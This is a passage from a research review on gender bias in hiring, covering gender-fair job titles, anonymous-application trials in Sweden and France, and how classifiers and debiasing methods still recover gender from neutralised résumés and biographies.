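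Gorny and colleagues suggest that a job title can change women's minds only if they are unsure how welcoming the employer will be. Women hold 16% of German jobs in IT, 44% in business and 54% in marketing. In IT they may expect too little for three extra characters to convince them, and in marketing they may already expect a welcoming employer. This is plausible, and it fits the further finding that IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry did attract more women. But Gorny and colleagues did not specify in advance which field would show an effect, so a positive result in one field out of three needs to be replicated.

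They also asked people who work in recruitment to choose titles for advertisements. Those who chose gender-fair titles tended to support gender equality. Such a title is therefore fairly reliable evidence of an employer's attitude to equality, though it would be less reliable if software added the gender-fair ending for everybody.

### Whom readers picture

"Ingeniera/o" and "Entwickler:in" mention women rather than hiding gender. Wording that leaves gender out might affect readers differently, because they can still assume a gender.

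Del Carpio and Fujiwara cite English-language experiments from 1978 to 1990 in which "he", used for people in general, made readers think of men. Replacing "he" with "they" or a neutral noun may not remove this bias completely, since the collective noun in Tibblin and colleagues' experiment still produced a slight bias towards men.

The occupation in a job advert may affect readers' assumptions about gender more than the wording does. Gaucher and colleagues had 43 students guess what share of the people in each advertised job were women. Masculine wording lowered the average guess by about 6 percentage points compared with feminine wording. The average guess was about 40 points lower for male-dominated jobs, such as engineer, than for female-dominated ones, such as nurse.

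### Applications without names

Experiments with anonymous applications test whether employers choose differently when they can't see an applicant's gender. They are only indirect evidence about rewriting, because the organisers removed names and other details or replaced the application with a form, but did not reword anyone's prose.

Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007; journal version 2012), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, studied 3,529 applicants for 109 openings in the city administration of Gothenburg, Sweden. In two districts, applicants filled in a standard form about their education and experience, with instructions to leave out anything that revealed their gender or origin, including the name of their school. Managers chose whom to interview from the forms alone, then received the full applications. A third district hired as usual.

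The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each group was to succeed than its comparison group, after adjusting for qualifications.

| | Ordinary applications | Anonymous applications |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men: interview | −6.0 | +2.8 |
| Women compared with men: job offer | −3.8 | +2.9 |
| Non-Western compared with Swedish origin: interview | −8.9 | −0.4 |
| Non-Western compared with Swedish origin: job offer | −2.1 | −2.4 |

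Anonymity seems to have removed the disadvantage that women and applicants of non-Western origin had in getting an interview. Women also received more job offers, but the other group did not, perhaps because managers rejected them after meeting them in person.

This was not a randomised experiment. The two anonymous districts had volunteered, and the third took part as a comparison although its personnel office disliked the idea. The job-offer figures rest on only 167 offers. Among interviewed applicants, women did much better in the anonymous districts than in the ordinary one, even though managers could by then see their gender. Hiding gender on the form can't directly explain that, so managers in the third district may have been less inclined to hire women.

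Early in the trial, employees anonymised ordinary applications by hand, but the districts gave this up because it was far too slow, which is a practical argument for software. About 11% of the forms that replaced this method still revealed where the applicant had studied.

### When hiding details backfires

A French experiment, reported in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015), had the stronger design and found the opposite result. The public employment service sent CVs to firms that were hiring, and a random draw decided whether a firm received ordinary CVs or ones without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children.

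J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France* mainly reports results for minority candidates, meaning people from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods, and not for women. These candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary CVs, and 13 points less likely with anonymous CVs. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. First, firms could refuse to take part, and 62% of those invited accepted. With ordinary CVs, the participants were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that refused were, so the experiment mostly placed limits on employers who didn't need them. Second, the participants had paid less attention to employment gaps and other bad signs when they knew that a candidate came from a disadvantaged background. Without that knowledge, they no longer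 made this allowance.

Hiding a candidate's gender could also hide the reason for a gap in her career. If she took two years off after having a child, a rewrite that removes any mention of the child leaves the recruiter with two unexplained years. This helps her only if the recruiter would hold having a child against her more than an unexplained gap.

The two trials' results are more consistent than they first appear. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* points out that anonymity can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it. In the Gothenburg district that used ordinary applications, women and applicants of non-Western origin were at a clear disadvantage, while the French employers who volunteered for the trial had treated minority candidates almost the same as others.

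The size of the problem also varies for gender. In a test by the French research institute IPP (2021), researchers answered several thousand job offers in 11 professions with invented CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Employers called back men and women with French first names at the same overall rate, about a third. Hiding gender from those employers at that stage would have changed little on average, although differences between professions could cancel out in that average. Åslund and Nordström Skans cite a Swedish study of an online CV database in which women were 15% less likely to be contacted because employers used information about gender.

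### Applicants react too

In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) studied both sides of hiring in an online experiment in the United States. Some participants acted as recruiters and earned more if they picked candidates who had done well on a coding test. The CVs were a few lines long and listed the candidate's education, favourite subject and results on two of the ten test questions. In half of the design, they also showed gender and age. When recruiters could see gender, they were less likely to hire a woman than another candidate with the same CV, especially among the top performers.

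Women were also more willing to apply when the CV hid their gender, while men applied equally often either way. But every candidate then learned that a recruiter had rejected them, and this put women off future applications more when the CV had been anonymous, which offset part of the benefit. A woman can't put an anonymous rejection down to prejudice against her gender, so it looks like a judgment of her skills. Boring and colleagues still estimate that anonymous hiring would select people who were no less skilled, with at least as many women among them.

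These CVs contained no prose, so deleting two fields was enough to hide gender completely. A real covering letter also contains implicit cues, and a recruiter may react to them even without guessing the writer's gender. Gaucher and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Madera, Hebl and Martin of recommendation letters for university jobs in psychology. The letters described women as more caring and less assertive than men, and candidates of either gender whose letters stressed caring traits were less likely to be hired. This suggests that rewriting such letters could help women more than deleting their names would, but the candidates may also have differed in other ways.

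None of these experiments used a program to rewrite the text. Del Carpio and Fujiwara's comes closest, because the staff followed written rules that software could also follow, but its readers were choosing jobs, not judging people. Dabas and colleagues' 15 readers saw automatic rewrites but judged only the sentences. A direct test would randomly give recruiters real applications either in the original wording or with the gender cues rewritten, and compare whom they invite. It would also need a third version in which a program reworded the text but kept the gender cues, because a language model tends to polish whatever it rewrites, and recruiters may prefer the polish.

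## Why can bias remain after the gender cues are gone?

Removing the name from an application may be enough to hide the applicant's gender from a recruiter. But a program trained on thousands of applications can pick up much weaker signals, so deleting the obvious cues may do little to stop it from treating men and women differently.

### Eleven words and a first name

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on the BiasBios biographies by deleting each person's first name and eleven words (such as "he", "she", "his" and "Mrs"), then training three occupation classifiers on what was left. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The gaps between men and women shrank but remained very large for some occupations.

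They plot the remaining gaps instead of listing them, and summarise them as a correlation between the gap in each occupation (women minus men) and the share of women who work in it:

| Classifier | Full text | Names and pronouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A correlation above 0.7 means that the classifiers still tended to recognise women better in mostly female occupations and men better in mostly male ones. A recruiter who relied on them would still tend to make an existing imbalance worse. (The correlation doesn't show how big the gaps are, only how closely they follow the gender balance.)

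De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much gender information was left in the stripped biographies by training classifiers to predict gender from them. The training data had 1,000 men and 1,000 women for each of 21 occupations, so occupation could not help predict gender. The classifiers were right for 65.5% to 68.2% of the biographies, against 50% by chance. The neural network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A longer deletion list would have removed these, but the researchers found so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

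After the pronouns were removed, the occupation network also put more weight on the word "women" for every occupation, seemingly as a substitute. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting pronouns to hiding musicians behind a curtain at an orchestra audition. The jury can still guess a musician's gender from the sound of their shoes, so orchestras also lay a carpet.

### Forty thousand words

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, deleted far more. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. Because men and women often have different work histories, the researchers paired each man's résumé with one from a woman who had the same degree and field, similar skills and nearly the same years of experience, which produced 174,000 pairs. They then removed cues step by step and measured how well a classifier could still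 tell the genders apart, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Deleted so far | Gender classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.78 |
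| Also the 10,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.64 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling words | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a language model for long documents, scored 0.82 on the stripped résumés, while the word-counting classifier scored 0.75 on the same résumés. Some of the apparent protection therefore came from using a weak classifier.

The words BigBird associated most strongly with men included "eagle" and "scout" (Eagle Scout is a rank in the American Boy Scouts), "forklift" and "sergeant". Those it associated most strongly with women included "ballet", "secretarial", and "Grace" and "Hopper", probably from the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. Among adverbs, "aggressively" was associated with men and "collaboratively" with women. The explicit cues "his", "mom" and "lady" were also among the most telling words because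 the deletion list didn't contain them.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a program to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its predictions did not suffer until the gender AUC had fallen to about 0.7, which is roughly the step with 10,000 words. Beyond that they got worse, and by the time gender was almost undetectable the program was useless. (The paper credits the 5,000-word step with hiding gender perfectly, but its own results give that step an AUC of 0.76.)

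Both sides of this trade-off are uncertain. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one would probably have recovered some of the lost accuracy. A screening program trained on the stripped résumés might also have performed better on them. They measured the screening program's performance by how well it matched the firms' past decisions. If those decisions were biased, part of the drop in performance from hiding gender is due to the program no longer copying the bias.

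### How weak cues add up

A proxy is a feature that is not gender but is correlated with it and can stand in for it. Most of the words above are weak proxies, since plenty of women drive forklifts, but a program can combine them. If the cues $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are independent of one another within each gender, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(\text{man} \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_i \mid \text{woman})}{P(c_i \mid \text{man})}$$

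Suppose half of all applicants are women, and software removes the pronouns from an application. Five cues remain, each 1.5 times as common in women's applications as in men's. The odds that a woman wrote it are $1.5^5$, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the software also removes two of these cues, the odds are still 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

In that example all the cues point the same way, which is unusual. With three cues for a woman and two equally strong ones for a man, the odds that the applicant is a woman are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Suppose every application has five cues, and each cue points the right way for 60% of people. A program that guesses the gender most of the cues point to will be right for 68% of applicants, or 65% if only three cues are left. It would need about 40 such cues to be right for 90%.

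Real cues are not independent. "Eagle" and "scout" usually occur together, so once a reader has seen one, the other adds almost no evidence about gender. This makes the true odds less extreme than the formula suggests, but it doesn't help the rewriter much, because deleting only one of the two words leaves almost all of their evidence in the text.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested how well language models combine such cues by adding markers such as leisure activities to anonymised résumés. Without markers, the F1 score for guessing gender was 0.472, about what random guessing would give. With them, it ranged from 0.911 to 0.980, depending on the model. Human annotators who saw all the markers scored 0.96. The researchers chose the markers to signal gender, though, so hobbies on a real résumé would usually reveal less.

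The cues can also be words that seem neutral. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, with identifying details removed and gendered words neutralised. Gender was still easy to recover, mostly from a small set of neutral words such as "Fachkraft" ("skilled worker"). The résumés showed no consistent gender difference in assertive or caring language, so a program looking for stereotyped wording would have missed most of the cues.

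### When a cue is also a qualification

"Wellesley" is one of the words most strongly associated with women in the résumés Parasurama and Sedoc studied. Wellesley College is a women's college in Massachusetts, so an employer who sees the name can infer that the applicant is almost certainly a woman, but also that she has a degree from a well-regarded college. Deleting the name might protect her from prejudice, but it would also hide a qualification. Replacing it with "a selective liberal arts college" would keep most of the information about her degree.

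A specialism is harder to generalise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining differences between men's and women's biographies exist because men and women specialise in different things within an occupation. If women are more common among breast surgeons than among heart surgeons, "breast surgery" is a gender cue, but a hospital hiring a breast surgeon needs that information.

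Better wording doesn't always resolve this conflict. Suppose a program gives every biography a score that averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and treats men and women in the same job identically. If 80% of the women in the data are nurses but only 20% of the men are, the women's average score is 0.8 and the men's is 0.2. The score reveals something about gender simply because it is good at recognising nurses. With $\pi$ for the share of nurses in each gender and $\mu$ for the average score in each job, the difference is

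$$(\pi_{\text{women}} - \pi_{\text{men}})(\mu_{\text{nurse}} - \mu_{\text{surgeon}})$$

To make the averages equal, the program must either stop distinguishing nurses from surgeons or start scoring men and women in the same job differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for simple (linear) edits to the numbers that represent an image. Its medical example is a chest tube, which often accompanies the diagnosis that doctors want to predict from an X-ray.

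For hiring, this suggests hiding gender among applicants for the same job rather than across everyone in the data. Parasurama and Sedoc report separate classifier scores for people who applied to the same posting. In the matched sample, these scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 below the overall scores, so the classifier was mostly detecting something other than which jobs men and women had applied for.

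### Erasing gender inside a model

Some researchers leave the text unchanged and try to remove gender from the numbers a model computes from it. Their results are only an analogy for rewriting, because changing those numbers is a different operation from deleting a word. But they show that gender is hard to remove even for someone who can change every number directly.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors that earlier researchers had "debiased". The best-known method finds a gender direction $\vec{g}$, which runs roughly from "she" to "he", and subtracts each neutral word's component along it:

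$$\vec{w}\,' = \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

After debiasing, the vector for "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to those for "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, judged by the original vectors, and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. With a second method, which confines gender to one removable number in each vector during training, the match was 85.6%.

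Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide the bias. They warn that a résumé classifier could still learn to favour men from stereotyped words while being "oblivious" to gender. Their test shows that the information is still there, but it doesn't show that a hiring program would use it. Bartl and Leavy found nearly the same thing in word vectors trained on neutralised text. When Parasurama and Sedoc switched to debiased word vectors, their gender classifier's AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

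*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested gradient reversal, which trains an encoder to defeat a built-in classifier. The network predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, which has little to do with gender. By the end of training, the built-in gender classifier was about 50% accurate, so the removal seemed complete. But a new classifier trained on the finished representations was 58.5% accurate, compared with 60.1% when no removal was attempted. Using five built-in classifiers at once lowered this to 54.1%, but no setting removed gender, age and race completely.

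Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) replied to Elazar's earlier paper in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They tested the new classifier on people who were not in its training data. It correctly identified gender in 53.7% of other tweets from the same collection, 52.6% of tweets by a fresh sample of 100 authors, and 48% to 51% of texts from four further sources. Even when nobody had tried to remove gender, the classifier did little better than chance on the new sources, so it had apparently learned quirks of one small set of users.

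Barrett and colleagues call their point methodological and say it doesn't show whether adversarial removal works. But their point does make the 58.5% result weak evidence that a deployed program would discriminate. Elazar and Goldberg are still right that the built-in classifier's failure doesn't prove the information is gone. Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found more leakage.

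Later methods remove more of the gender information. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the direction it used, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict gender. On word vectors, this cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85.0%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen deletion works about as well as many repeated ones, and casts doubt on whether the repetition removes subtler bias.

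*LEACE* (2023) also needs only one step, which makes the average vector the same for men and women. The paper proves that no linear classifier can then predict gender better than guessing on the data used for the calculation. The table shows how the two erasure methods affected classifiers that predict occupation from BERT vectors of biographies. The gap is a root mean square over all occupations, which gives large gaps extra weight.

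| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null It Out | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, occupation classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap, even though the pronouns were still in the text. But refitting the occupation classifier to the erased vectors brought back about two thirds of the gap that LEACE had removed. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average vectors of men and women over the whole collection but not within each occupation, so female and male surgeons, for example, can still have different averages.

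A newer method aims to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to produce a vector that is independent of gender but that, combined with the gender label, lets a second network rebuild the original. On BERT's representations of biographies, this lowered accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting occupation was about 74%. At that level of erasure, the best earlier method reached only 61% on occupation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) had found that strong erasure often loses a large part of the representation.

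Simai and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender. That assumption is false where most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. They acknowledge that erasing gender cues does not guarantee fairness.

### Biased decisions in the training data

Suppose that past recruiters called back 30% of the men and 20% of the equally qualified women. If the rewritten applications contained no trace of gender, a program trained on them would predict the average, 25%, for everybody, and rewriting would have removed the bias. If the applications still contained the five cues from the earlier example, the program could predict 21% for an applicant who is 88% likely to be a woman and 29% for a man with five opposite cues. Removing two cues from each narrows the difference from about 8 points to about 5.

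Hiding gender perfectly wouldn't repair every biased decision either. If the recruiters also marked people down for career breaks, the program would learn to do the same from the record of who got a callback, which the rewriter doesn't change. This would hurt women more if they had taken more breaks.

Parasurama and Sedoc cite Amazon's résumé tool, which made headlines in 2018. It had learned from past hiring that men were more likely to get the job. Although it was not given the applicants' gender, it favoured words that men used more, such as "executed" and "captured".

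### Associations from earlier text

Most programs that read applications today build on a model trained on a huge amount of other text, so removing gender cues from the applications leaves the model's earlier associations in place. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed this by training a neural network on biographies without pronouns, then giving it biographies that contained "she". The network put a lot of weight on the word, even more than a network trained with pronouns did. Its training biographies never contained "she", but its word vectors came from other text.

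Language models can react to cues much subtler than a pronoun. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) study how an irrelevant detail affects what a model writes about someone. For example, a model told that a person likes yellow may write that they drive a school bus. They found that a gendered concept pushed the output towards a stereotype about as much when it was only present in the scene as when the person engaged with it. A rewriter that neutralised every statement about an applicant could therefore still leave a cue in a sentence about something else.

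### Unequal content

Sometimes the texts differ because they report different things. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* changed every letter to use "she", but classifiers still predicted the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Masking the most telling words lowered this only to 60%. Always answering "male" might have been more accurate, so the F1 score, averaged over both genders, is a more useful measure. Before the masking, it was 57%, compared with about 41% for always answering "male", so the letters contained implicit cues, though fairly weak ones.

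De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn profiles in which women described their accomplishments more modestly than men did. A rewriter can make a modest sentence more confident, but it can't recover an achievement the writer left out. It also can't remove differences in the work people were given. If a hospital let a male trainee run a clinical trial and asked a female trainee to organise the rota, accurate letters about them will differ however neutral the wording is. Even GenWriter, which narrowed the gaps, could only leave a blank where a biography lacked a detail.

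### Checking for bias without gender labels

Calculating a true positive rate gap requires knowing who is a man and who is a woman. Without gender labels, an auditor of De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier would miss its 16.5-point gap for surgeons and see only that it had recognised about 686 of every 1,000 surgeons, which doesn't look alarming. Deleting gender can therefore leave the bias in place and remove the means of detecting it. It also makes better rewriting harder to develop, since a program that learns to hide gender usually needs labelled examples, and He and colleagues point out the same about erasing an attribute from a representation.

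An employer could keep applicants' self-reported gender in a separate file, linked by application number, and give the screening program only the rewritten text. An auditor would get the gender file and the program's decisions. Parasurama and Sedoc's data was organised much like this, with gender in its own field beside the résumé text, so they could strip the text and still measure what was left. They also recommend setting fairness rules for the outcome, such as a minimum share of women on a shortlist, and these rules need the gender labels too.

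BiasBios takes its gender labels from the pronouns in the biographies, so anyone who neutralised the text before recording the labels would have lost the information needed to calculate a gender gap.

Storing gender separately also has drawbacks. The employer has to protect a sensitive file, and applicants may not believe that recruiters never see it. Some will decline to answer, which makes estimates less precise. For example, the recognition rate for De-Arteaga and colleagues' 146 female surgeons has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which would rise to about 11 if only half of them had stated their gender. Guessing the missing answers from first names would add more errors.
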